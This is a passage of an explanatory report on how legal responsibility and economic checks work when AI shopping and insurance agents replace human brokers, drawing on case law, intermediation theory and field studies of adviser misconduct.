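# Who bears responsibility when AI agents replace human intermediaries in transactions

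## What brokers, agents and advisers do, and who answers for them

An intermediary is a person or firm that arranges a transaction between other parties, advises on it or carries it out. An insurance broker finds a policy for a homeowner. A real estate broker brings buyers to a house and negotiates the price, an investment adviser recommends funds and often places the orders, and a travel agent books flights and hotels. Clients hand over these tasks because they lack the time or knowledge to do them well. This also makes it hard for them to judge the results, and courts, legislatures and the professions have developed ways to hold intermediaries responsible for bad work.

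Software has begun to take over part of the job. In August 2026 the insurer Plymouth Rock launched a plugin that gives homeowners in six US states a personalized quote inside ChatGPT, without a web form or a human agent (Recamara, 2026, *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice*). The insurer Kin opened its quoting to ChatGPT in October (Recamara, 2026, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*). Other software also makes purchases. Amazon's "Buy for Me" buys goods from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026, *Designing Loyalty*). When such software makes an expensive mistake, there is no broker to blame, and lawyers disagree about who should be held responsible.

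### What an intermediary checks

Finding a deal is only part of an intermediary's work. A competent one also checks the deal, and these checks are its oversight functions.

An intermediary's most basic task is to check the counterparty, the party on the other side of the deal. This includes checking whether the person selling a house owns it, or whether an insurer is licensed and solvent. Another task is to check suitability, or whether the product fits the particular client. *Directive (EU) 2016/97 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) makes this second check compulsory for insurance. Anyone who sells a policy must first establish the customer's "demands and needs", and may propose only a contract consistent with them.

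California has required less of insurance agents. In *Free v. Republic Insurance* (1992), a homeowner alleged that he had asked his agents every year for a decade whether his policy would pay to rebuild his house, and that they always said yes. The policy did not cover the rebuilding. The California Court of Appeal held that the agents had no general duty to advise him on this, but that once they chose to answer, they had to do so with reasonable care. A client in California may therefore get this check only by asking for it.

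Intermediaries are also supposed to disclose their conflicts of interest. Many earn commission, which gives them a reason to steer clients toward the option that pays them more, whether or not it serves the client best. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, mention the real estate broker who favors a property with a higher commission and the financial adviser who routes trades through a brokerage that kicks back fees. A client who knows about the payment can at least give the advice less weight.

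A human intermediary can also refuse a bad deal. A broker who sees that the client's budget will not buy what the client wants can tell the client or decline to place the policy. The agents in the *Free* case had similar choices. The court noted that the homeowner could have secured enough cover through a guaranteed-replacement clause or an agreed valuation of the building. By his account, the agents mentioned neither option and gave an opinion they could have declined to give.

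The remaining functions matter mostly after a loss. An intermediary keeps records of what the client asked for and what it recommended. Without them, a dispute comes down to one person's memory against another's. The intermediary also gives the client someone to sue, with a name, an address and either some money or an insurer. This works as a check because the prospect of a lawsuit is one reason for the intermediary to take the other checks seriously.

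### What makes a human intermediary answer

Four supports stand behind human accountability: duties to the client, a licence that the intermediary can lose, professional liability insurance, and a supervising firm.

The main duties are care and loyalty, and their scope varies by trade. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of a financial adviser, who may breach the duty of care by failing to understand a product, or the duty of loyalty by trading a client's account repeatedly to generate fees, even if the trades are skilful. ZwillGen adds that training and checklists can help a lot with care but much less with loyalty, because disloyal advice does not always look like bad work.

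Licensing lets regulators act against intermediaries even when no client sues. Arkansas's insurance code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a person to hold a licence to "sell, solicit, or negotiate insurance". The European Parliament and Council require insurance intermediaries in the EU to show professional knowledge and complete at least 15 hours of training or development a year. The people who sell the insurance must have a clean record on property and financial crime, and must not have gone bankrupt unless they have since been rehabilitated under national law. Insurers may deal only with registered intermediaries, so an intermediary that a regulator removes from the register can no longer do business with them.

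Liability insurance can compensate a client who wins a claim against a broker with no money. A regulation on EUR-Lex sets the current EU minimum cover at €1,564,610 for each claim and €2,315,610 a year for all claims together. An intermediary does not need its own policy if the insurer or other firm it acts for provides the cover or takes full responsibility for the intermediary's actions.

That exception concerns the supervising firm. Employers generally answer for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). Firms also have duties of their own. According to ZwillGen, licensed professionals today answer for malpractice and disloyalty, firms for their management and supervision, and toolmakers for defects in their tools. Regulators can fine or disqualify. Of these, only the professional owes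 loyalty directly to the client.

The duty of care requires a broker to do what a reasonable broker would have done, and someone has to work out what that is. Cheong and colleagues argue that licensing exams, malpractice rulings, professional codes and liability insurance premiums have together produced a working standard over decades. They find nothing equivalent for AI agents. Benchmarks exist, but they rank models against one another, and a court cannot derive a standard of acceptable conduct from a ranking.

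Computers entered this work long ago without changing who was responsible for it. Advocate's *Burned out and underinsured* quotes a January 1992 message in which a regional manager at Farmers, a large US insurer, told agents about a new computer program for estimating the cost of rebuilding a house. Agents who used such programs as tools still dealt with the client and answered for the estimate. Hinshaw's *Insurance Agency Potentially Liable for Use of a Cost Estimator Program* reports a New York case in which a federal court endorsed the rule that an agent who undertakes to estimate replacement value must do so with reasonable care.

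That person has to exercise some judgment, though. ZwillGen gives the hypothetical example of a single adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 software-managed accounts. The worry is fair, because the adviser would still be licensed and insured but would give almost no attention to any one client.

### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that takes a goal from a user and acts on it, for example by comparing offers, negotiating and buying. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, but an AI agent, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, works through several steps with little human involvement, using outside tools and databases. Some AI agents pause for approval before each action and others run a whole task unsupervised, and someone other than the user may make that choice.

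In law, an agent is a person or firm that agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control, and owes duties as a result. Software is not an agent in this sense, even when it is called one. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment. Human insurance agents normally are legal agents, but some act for the insurer and others for the customer. In *Weinlood v Fisher Assocs Inc*, a Kansas court treated an independent agency as its client's legal agent and held it liable for failing to obtain the policy the client had requested.

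A broker's client usually knows whom to blame, but the user of an AI agent deals with several companies, some of which the user doesn't see. The agent provider offers the AI agent to the public. The model developer, which may be the same company, trained the underlying language model. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers the service, while many smaller providers build on a model that someone else trained. The AI agent may shop on a platform, an online service such as a marketplace or comparison site that brings buyers and sellers together. The counterparty is the party on the other side of the transaction. A payment firm, such as a bank or card network, moves the money.

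One company can hold several of these positions at once. With "Buy for Me", Amazon provides the AI agent and also runs a marketplace that competes with the shops the agent buys from. When the positions are split among several companies, the developer's training, the provider's hidden instructions and the user's request all shape what the agent does, and Cheong and colleagues conclude that none of these parties alone fits the legal role of a broker. The counterparty may not know that software is involved. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an AI agent today typically presents the credentials its user shared with it, so it looks like the user to the seller. Courts and regulators then have no record tying a harmful purchase to the company responsible.

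### Whom the deal binds, and who makes good the loss

People discussing responsibility for AI agents often confuse the legal question of who is bound by a deal with the question of who must compensate a person who loses by it.

When a human intermediary makes a deal, the law distinguishes fairly clearly between who is bound by it and who is liable for harm. A legal agent that acts within its authority, meaning what it may do on the principal's behalf, binds the principal to the deal, even when the agent simply makes a mistake, as in the case Cheong and colleagues describe. But the agent is liable to the principal for harm caused by its breach of duty. If a broker breaches its duty by buying a homeowner a policy with too low a limit, the insurer can insist on that limit, and the homeowner can recover the shortfall from the broker.

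The California Court of Appeal addressed both questions in *Desai v. Farmers Ins. Exch.* (1996). Narendra Desai alleged that he had asked an insurance agency for cover that would pay the full cost of rebuilding, and that the agency inspected his property and assured him he had it. An earthquake and a fire then destroyed three buildings. His loss came to $546,757, and Farmers agreed to pay $158,734. On the contract, the judges held that Farmers could not rely on the policy's $150,000 limit when other wording guaranteed replacement cost. On compensation, they held that a client generally cannot sue an agent merely for not recommending more cover, but can sue for a "failure to deliver the agreed-upon coverage", which is what Desai alleged. Farmers might also be liable for the agency's negligence. The court ruled before any trial, so Desai still had to prove his allegations.

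For AI agents, whom the deal binds is probably the easier question. If the software is the user's instrument, the user is bound by what it buys. Being bound does not mean the user must also absorb the loss, just as it did not for Desai. But there is no obvious counterpart to the broker, who undertook to get the choice right.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks an AI agent for home insurance that is "enough to rebuild, under $1,500 a year". The AI agent buys a policy for $1,380 a year with a cap of $250,000, and the insurer pays the agent provider $140 for the sale. A policy at $1,450 would have covered the full rebuilding cost of $400,000. The house burns down, and the policy leaves $150,000 of the rebuilding cost uncovered.

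Both policies fit the budget, but only the one that cost $70 a year more provided the cover the homeowner asked for. If a human broker in California had chosen the cheaper policy, the homeowner could argue, as Desai did, that the broker failed to deliver the requested cover. The argument would be somewhat weaker than Desai's, because nobody in the example assures the homeowner that the policy is adequate.

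Gaps of this size are common. In *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2025) studied 4,859 policyholders affected by the December 2021 Marshall Fire near Boulder, Colorado. They estimate that 74% had too little cover to rebuild and that 36% had less than three-quarters of what they needed. The policy in the example covers 62.5% of the rebuilding cost. Their model of how people choose insurers suggests that this happens because buyers compare premiums and largely overlook differences in cover. An AI agent that sorted quotes only by price would make the same mistake.

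The agent in the example may have chosen the policy because it was cheaper or because it earned the agent provider $140. The first would suggest incompetence and the second steering, but the homeowner sees only the policy and can't tell which happened. A court could question a human broker on the witness stand, but with an AI agent, someone would need the logs and hidden instructions, which are held by the companies the homeowner might want to sue.

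## Economic theory: which checks an intermediary supplies

The simplest economic explanation for intermediaries is that they save their clients time. Buyers have to find a seller, compare offers, negotiate, and make sure the other side delivers. Economists call the expense of these tasks transaction costs. If intermediaries only reduced these costs, cheap software could replace them and clients would lose little.

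Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs strongly influence how firms organize themselves. An AI agent can request many quotes at once and keep negotiating long after a person would have given up. The paper predicts that people will adopt AI agents first where they already pay human intermediaries, as in real estate, job hunting and investment. Someone who buys a house once a decade could draw on the experience of millions of transactions. But these gains are not guaranteed. Applications that take little effort to send can swamp employers, and sellers may respond to better comparison by making their prices harder to understand.

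Shahidi and colleagues set aside the engineering problem of making AI agents reliable, which they call substantial, and describe liability for mistakes as contested. Older economic models address both issues more directly by explaining why clients pay someone else to check a deal and what gives the checker a reason to do it honestly. These models are about banks, dealers and advisers, so what follows about AI agents is mostly inference.

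### One checker in place of ten thousand

*Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains banks as a way of sharing the cost of checking borrowers. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simplified version with numbers.

A business needs $1 million, and 10,000 savers have $100 each. The project has an 80% chance of being worth $1.4 million and will otherwise be worth $1 million, but only the owner will see which. Any saver can find out by spending $200, which is twice what that saver is lending. If they all did, they would spend $2 million to check on a $1 million loan.

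Savers who don't check can only threaten to close the business if it repays less than a fixed amount. To earn an average return of 5%, they must set that amount at $1,312,500. In the bad case the business cannot pay that much, and Diamond assumes that closing it recovers nothing. The savers therefore destroy a $1 million business one time in five, for an average loss of $200,000.

A single banker could do the checking for $200, but the savers can't see whether the banker did it or is keeping some of the money. Diamond's solution puts the banker under the same threat as the business. The banker promises the savers a fixed amount and loses the bank if they receive less. This achieves nothing for a bank with one loan, because the bank fails whenever the borrower falls short. A bank with two unrelated loans fails only when both go wrong, which happens 4% of the time.

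Keeping the banker honest still costs money. The banker must earn enough to make checking worthwhile, which comes to about $61,000 per loan, including the $200 for the check. The 4% risk of losing $2 million adds $80,000, or $40,000 per loan. The total is about $101,000 per loan, roughly half the cost of going without checks. (Diamond's own figure is $140,800, because he counts the whole $80,000 against each loan. Delegation wins either way.) His general condition is

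K + D ≤ min(S, m × K)

where K is the cost of one check, D is the cost per borrower of keeping the checker honest, S is what checking saves, and m is the number of lenders.

Software could greatly reduce K. If an AI agent did each saver's check for $1, all 10,000 checks would cost $10,000, and the savers would no longer need the two-loan banker. But a saver who relies on an AI agent has still delegated the check and still can't see whether it was done well. Diamond's banker has a bank to lose, but cheaper computing doesn't give the agent's provider anything similar to lose, so D remains even when K is close to zero.

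Diamond also shows that D shrinks as a bank adds more loans, provided that the loans do not all go bad together. He concedes that real borrowers' troubles are correlated. An AI agent's mistakes may be even more correlated, because one faulty model can make the same mistake for every user, whereas a thousand brokers tend to make different ones. The model's provider then faces all the claims at once.

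### Experts and certifiers

Intermediaries can also help when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners who value their good cars at $8,000 will keep them, leaving only the bad cars for sale. Economists call this adverse selection. A dealer who can tell the cars apart could buy a good one for $8,500 and sell it for $9,500, and the seller, dealer and buyer would all gain, as long as buyers had some reason to trust the dealer.

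*Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) shows that a middleman can make such a market better off in every equilibrium of a fairly general bargaining model. *Adverse Selection with Competitive Inspection* (Biglaiser and Friedman, 1999) finds that efficient trade is impossible in its model without middlemen, who inspect the goods and sort buyers and sellers.

AI agents should be able to take over inspection when the evidence is online, as with a car's accident records or an insurer's licence, but someone still has to look at the car itself. More accurate inspection can also weaken sellers' incentive to improve quality. In Biglaiser and Li (2018), *Middlemen*, sellers choose how much effort to put into quality, and they make the least effort when the middleman's information is perfect or when there are many middlemen. In this model, if inspection is perfect, buyers assume that anyone selling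 to them directly has a bad product. Sellers of good products then have to use the middleman, who can take the profit that would have rewarded their effort. If most buyers shopped through one very accurate AI agent, sellers might face the same problem.

The middleman in that model buys goods before reselling them, so it risks its own money each time it judges their quality. A broker or an AI agent recommends goods it never owns. If it misjudges their quality, the client bears the loss unless the law or a contract provides otherwise.

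A certifier, which reports on goods that other people sell, is a closer comparison. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns the quality of each product and decides how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade, because buyers are suspicious of products without a certificate and sellers pay to avoid that suspicion. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn.

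An AI agent that tells a homeowner only that a policy "meets your requirements" is giving this kind of pass mark. Software makes a full report almost free to produce, but Lizzeri's certifier withholds information because doing so is profitable, not to save effort. Users may therefore learn more if they can easily get a second opinion from a competing AI agent.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) conclude that when transparency benefits society, it is better for sellers to pay the certifier than for buyers to do so. Certifiers that sell to buyers have a reason to keep the market opaque, because opacity increases the demand for inspection. The paper's model concerns product quality, and the conflict is different when an adviser has to decide which of several products suits a particular client. Still, charging users a subscription may not be enough to make an AI agent forthcoming.

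### The power to refuse

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the legal responsibility of people who neither commit wrongdoing nor mainly benefit from it but could prevent it. Accountants and lawyers, for example, can make it harder for a client to commit fraud by refusing to help. Huang summarizes Kraakman's three conditions for a good gatekeeper: it can detect or stop the misconduct effectively, it can do so more cheaply than law enforcement, and it already has some incentive to try.

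Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, notes that gatekeepers' success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone less scrupulous. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability should exist only where adding it to the liability of wrongdoers and their firms deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish.

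A large agent provider could be a better gatekeeper than any broker, since it could block a fraudulent seller for millions of users at once. But the seller could then look for a careless provider, and a user who disliked a refusal could switch to another app in minutes. The provider would also have to design its agent to refuse, which would lose it some sales. Gatekeeping theory deals mainly with misconduct, so it is much less useful for a homeowner whose insurer is honest but whose policy covers too little.

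### Whose interest the advice serves

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) model suitability directly in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*. Two firms sell competing products, A and B, and can reach the customer only through an adviser. The adviser has private information about the customer's needs and uses it to form a probability q that A is the better fit. Each firm pays the adviser a commission if its product sells. The adviser also gains w if the customer buys the suitable product rather than the unsuitable one. This gain can come from fines, reputation, professional ethics or the threat of losing a licence.

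If fA and fB are the commissions, the adviser does better by recommending A whenever

q > 1/2 − (fA − fB) / 2w

If the commissions are equal, the threshold is one half, and the adviser recommends the product that is more likely to fit the customer. Suppose instead that A pays a commission of $140 and B pays $60. If w is $400, the adviser recommends A whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being the better fit. If w is $100, the threshold falls to 10%, and if w is below $80, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

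Only the difference between the firms' commissions biases the advice. When two firms have the same costs, competition leads them to offer equal commissions and the bias disappears, though both pay more when the adviser cares less about suitability. Commissions can be useful, because a firm with lower costs can afford to pay more and so attracts more customers. Mandatory disclosure reduces all commissions, but it reduces the lower-cost firm's most. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore find that disclosure can reduce efficiency when advisers care a lot about suitability, and increases it when they care little. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), Ottaviani says disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation does not matter.

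Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents, unlike people, get no satisfaction from being paid. That removes one motive for steering, but the agent's provider still wants the commission and decides how the software ranks products. The provider may have no professional licence to lose, and its reputation may not suffer much, because users rarely learn about the better policy they didn't buy. If these factors make w low for AI agents, the model implies that disclosure is better.

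But the model also assumes that customers understand the adviser's incentives and discount the advice accordingly. A user who thinks software is neutral would not discount its advice, and would be easier to steer than the customer in the model.

Platforms have a related conflict of interest. In the theory of two-sided markets that Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole developed in the early 2000s, a platform has to attract two groups, such as shoppers and shops. Its profit depends on how it divides its charges between them, as well as on the total. Platforms often profit by charging one group very little and making money from the other. The platform needs the group it charges little to keep coming, so it has a reason to treat them reasonably well. That incentive is weaker than a duty of loyalty, which would require the platform to put the buyer first even when the seller was paying.

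Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, apply a similar concern to AI agents. They call an AI agent supplied by a platform a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that customers borrow at a bowling alley. It works smoothly with the platform's systems but may favor the platform's interests or ignore offers elsewhere. An AI agent that users bring themselves should be more loyal to them, though platforms may limit its access. They also suggest that some AI agents will be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. Users who brought one of those to a platform could avoid the platform's conflict of interest, but the agent could favor its advertisers instead.

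### Which parts of the job software takes

AI agents may replace an intermediary only in the functions that software performs well. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) expect agents to "unbundle certain intermediary functions while leaving others intact" at publishers, record labels and the societies that collect royalties. Software can make it cheaper to find works, negotiate licences and monitor compliance, but creators would still want someone to put up capital, absorb risk, market their work and back it with their reputation. Jurcys and Fenwick think established companies would then have to justify their fees for each function separately.

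The work of insurance brokers seems to divide in a similar way, although the comparison is loose because brokers do not finance their clients. Software can cheaply search, compare, and keep records, since these tasks are information processing, but compensating a client for bad advice takes money and a legal obligation to pay it.

A broker's commission covers both search and checks, and clients may not notice that they are paying for the checks. An agent provider that offers only search can charge less. If enough clients leave for the lower price, brokers will have less income to pay for insurance and supervision, even if clients would have wanted these protections after a loss.

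### Who should bear the loss

A standard principle in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, so that this party has a reason to take the precaution. The law's choice would matter much less if people could bargain freely and everyone could pay, because the parties could reassign the loss by contract. But users of an AI agent rarely negotiate its terms, and the company responsible for a mistake may not have enough money to cover the loss.

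A hypothetical AI agent buys home insurance for 10,000 users at $1,500 each. Each year there is a 2% chance that it sends all of them to a fake insurer, which disappears with $15 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, or $30 per user. Verifying the insurer would take each user $50 worth of time, which is more than the $30 it could save. The agent provider could build the check into its software for $50,000 a year, well below the $300,000 expected loss, so the provider should bear the loss.

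Now suppose the provider has only $1 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. The check costs $50,000, so the provider saves money by skipping it and risking bankruptcy. If the loss occurs, users bear most of it. Even the EU's minimum cover for intermediaries, about €2.3 million a year, would be far too small to pay for the loss.

The law usually responds by making a richer party liable as well. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer answers for its employees' wrongs. Kraakman's 1998 review of the economics of this rule finds the case for it strongest when the employee cannot pay and the employer can both pay and control what the employee does. The employer may also be better than a court at working out who made the mistake. This makes the rule attractive for AI agents, whose users may be unable to tell which company caused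 a bad purchase.

The case for holding the richer party liable weakens when that party has little control. Kraakman cites the economist Alan Sykes's point that holding such a party liable can even reduce safety, because the party at fault then expects to face less liability. A model developer that cannot see how thousands of small providers use its model is arguably in this position. Making the developer liable would help compensate users and raise the price of risky uses, but it might do little to make any particular AI agent safer.

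Harm can also fall on people outside the arrangement. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an AI agent that operates a user's account on a platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, users and providers invest too little in it. If users have an unconditional right to use it, the provider invests too little in safety, because the platform and other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu favor protecting access only for agents that meet verifiable standards. Their simulations, which use illustrative numbers, show how this could reduce both problems.

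Liability can also discourage a company from looking for its own mistakes. Kraakman describes work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showing that a firm may monitor too little if the results could be used against it. Monitoring helps the firm prevent wrongdoing but also makes a court more likely to discover any that remains. A provider that keeps detailed logs of its AI agent's decisions faces the same dilemma. One solution is to reduce liability for firms that monitor properly, but a court would then have to decide what proper monitoring of an AI agent involves.

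## Field studies: how well human brokers and advisers did the job

A client who replaces a broker with an AI agent loses a check only if the broker performed it. Economists have tested whether brokers did so by sending undercover customers to ask for advice, reviewing disciplinary records, and comparing what brokers do for clients with what they do for themselves. Human intermediaries often matched products to clients poorly, though there is good evidence that they did better when the law required more of them.

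### Advice that fits the client

Life insurance in India is useful for testing whether agents give suitable advice, because the best product for a customer is often clear. A term policy pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while a whole-life policy is also a savings plan and has much higher premiums. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent trained people to ask insurance agents what to buy. The agents overwhelmingly recommended products that paid high commissions and were worse for the customer than an available alternative.

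In their 2013 draft, the three economists calculate that a term policy combined with a savings account can provide more than six times the value of a whole-life policy. In 60 pilot visits, the customer described needs that called for term insurance, and the agents gave the right advice 9% of the time. In the later experiments, agents recommended the inferior products in 60% to 90% of visits, depending on what the customer said.

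Commissions explain much of this. One Indian bank that sold MetLife policies capped the first-year commission at 35% of the premium for whole-life plans and 25% for term plans, and the whole-life premiums were much larger. Anagol and colleagues randomly varied which product customers needed and which one they said they preferred. Agents responded as strongly to a mistaken preference as to a real need, even when correcting the mistake would have earned them more. The researchers think that agents avoid contradicting customers because they might lose the sale.

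Agents were more likely to recommend a suitable product when the customer mentioned having already talked to another agent, and less likely when the customer seemed to know little about insurance. Mandatory disclosure did less to improve advice. In July 2010 India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to reveal their commissions on one type of policy, linked to the stock market. Agents became much less likely to propose that policy and instead recommended whole-life policies, which paid higher commissions that they didn't have to disclose. The theoretical case for disclosure assumes that advisers can't easily switch to products the rule doesn't cover.

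Each of these agents worked for a single insurer, so they could not have shopped around for the customer as an independent broker would. The experiments also did not measure whether agents persuade people who would otherwise go without insurance to buy it, which could be a large benefit even if the agents sell them the wrong policy.

US advisers have shown similar habits. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers, mostly in the Boston area. Some portfolios chased returns by loading up on whatever had recently gone up, while others held index funds, which track the market for a very low fee. The advisers encouraged the return-chasing, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. The few hundred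 visits were all introductory meetings, and advisers might do better once they know a client.

Advice is harder to grade when there is no obvious right answer. In a much larger exercise in 2011, the research firm Synovate made 1,200 mystery-shopping visits to advisers in 27 EU countries and judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues dispute the grading because Synovate counted a recommendation to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, whereas under standard financial theory a diversified portfolio should include shares. Anyone comparing an AI agent with a human adviser will first have to settle the same kind of disagreement.

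### What happens to advisers who break the rules

The poor advice that undercover audits catch is usually legal. Disciplinary records show how often advisers get into trouble, and whether licensing and supervision then keep them away from clients. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was more than 15% at some of the largest firms.

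The data in their 2016 draft cover about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015 with FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. FINRA requires advisers to disclose complaints, penalties and certain other events, and publishes these disclosures on a website called BrokerCheck. The researchers counted an event as misconduct only if it was fairly clear evidence of wrongdoing, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement or a final penalty from a regulator. They left out personal bankruptcies, pending complaints and complaints the adviser had won. About a quarter of the customer and regulatory disputes they analyzed involved an allegation that the investment was unsuitable.

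If misconduct were mostly bad luck, few advisers would have more than one case. An average adviser has a 0.6% chance of a new misconduct disclosure each year. Over the 11.25 years that Egan and colleagues assume an adviser keeps working after a first offence, the chance of at least one more would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^11.25 ≈ 6.5%

The share of repeat offenders was 38%. Advisers with a record were far more likely to offend than colleagues without one, even within the same firm, county and year.

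Employers do react to misconduct. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that 48% of advisers with recent misconduct leave their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But about half of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, so roughly three-quarters of all advisers who commit misconduct are still in the industry a year later. Those who find new jobs tend to move to smaller firms that pay less and employ more people with similar records. These firms are also less likely to fire them for further misconduct.

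Clients could avoid many of these advisers by looking up their records. Egan and colleagues suspect that many clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary households and in counties with more retired people and fewer college graduates. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) found that "naming and shaming" the firms with high misconduct rates was associated with a 10% reduction in misconduct.

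The licensing system therefore keeps a public record of individual advisers but often leaves clients to act on it. The record also omits most of the behavior that the undercover audits found. Moving a client from a cheap index fund into an expensive one, for example, would probably not appear on BrokerCheck.

### Selling a house with and without a broker

A real estate broker usually knows better than the seller whether an offer is good enough. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) tests how brokers use that knowledge by comparing the sales of their clients' houses with the sales of their own. The data covered nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 houses that belonged to brokers. Allowing for differences between the houses, the brokers' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

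Brokers have little reason to wait for a better offer on a client's house. Levitt and Syverson found that brokers' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable client homes, which is $11,100 on a $300,000 house. If the commission is 6% and the broker personally keeps a quarter of it, holding out for that extra money brings the seller about $10,400 and the broker $167. Brokers may also maintain their homes better or simply be more patient than other people. But the gap was larger where brokers had a greater information advantage, which suggests that at least part of it comes from the advice they give clients.

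Buyers' brokers can also steer their clients away from houses that would earn the broker a lower commission. In *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2017), Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Sellers there typically offered a commission to the buyer's broker, who could see the amount offered for each house. Houses with lower commissions were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell. The economists checked whether unusual sellers or less effort by the seller's own broker could explain this, and concluded that the main cause was buyers' brokers avoiding these houses. The buyers presumably never found out which houses they weren't shown. A 2024 legal settlement stopped US brokers from advertising such offers on their shared listing services, so the pattern may have changed.

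*The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné, 2009) compared two groups of houses in Madison, Wisconsin. Owners advertised the first group themselves on a local website, and brokers listed the second on the Multiple Listing Service, the database that brokers share. Owners who sold through the website got prices that were no lower, even before counting the commission they saved. But houses advertised on the website took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. More patient sellers tended to choose the website, so it is harder to tell how much brokers sped up sales.

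The Madison study is the nearest thing to an experiment in removing the intermediary, and sellers without one lost nothing on price. But if brokers prevent disputes over undisclosed defects or botched paperwork, the benefit would show up less in the price than in lawsuits and repair bills after the sale, which the study did not cover.

### What a fiduciary duty changes

It is hard to tell whether legal responsibility improves advice, because intermediaries with stricter duties usually differ from others in other ways too. Investment advisers in the US owe their clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. Brokers, who mainly carry out transactions and sell products, traditionally had only to make suitable recommendations. Yet Egan and colleagues found that investment advisers were more likely than other advisers to be disciplined for misconduct. They suggest this may be because investment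 advisers deal with less sophisticated clients. A stricter duty also makes more behavior punishable, so a higher rate of discipline doesn't necessarily mean worse advice.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, deal with this problem by using differences between states. Courts in some states, but not others, hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law, which judges develop case by case. The study uses records of individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a customer pays an insurer now for income later. Annuities are complicated and sellers often earn a commission on them, which leaves a lot of room for bad advice.

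Comparing whole states could be misleading because their residents may differ in wealth or willingness to take risks. The three economists therefore focus on areas on either side of a state border, where customers should be more alike. They also use investment advisers as a comparison group, because investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty in both states. If only brokers' sales change at the border, local economic conditions are unlikely to be the reason.

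They found that fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. A $100,000 annuity that grew by 3% a year would be worth about $134,400 after ten years. At 3.25%, it would be worth about $137,700, or about $3,300 more. The gain is modest for any one customer, but the annuity market is large and many people hold annuities for decades.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the average quality of advice can change even if no firm behaves differently. Suppose 100 firms each sell the same amount, and half earn their customers 3% while the other half earn them 2%. The average return is 2.5%. If 16 of the worse firms leave, the average rises to about 2.6%. If 16 of the better firms leave, it falls to about 2.4%.

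Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled the market to find out which kind of change had taken place. A fiduciary duty can raise fixed costs, such as legal advice and compliance staff, which a firm must pay however good its advice is. Higher fixed costs drive some firms out, but not necessarily the ones that serve customers badly. The duty can also make poor advice more expensive, because a firm that gives it is more likely to lose a lawsuit, and so firms that stay in business have a reason to improve. The economists found evidence of both effects. In their simulations, making the duty stricter than it is now improved advice further.

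Opponents of fiduciary duties often argue that brokers will respond by dropping customers who are not worth the legal risk. Bhattacharya and colleagues report in an earlier draft that annuity sales volume did not fall, which suggests that the remaining firms picked up the business. But sales could have shifted from small customers to large ones without lowering the total.

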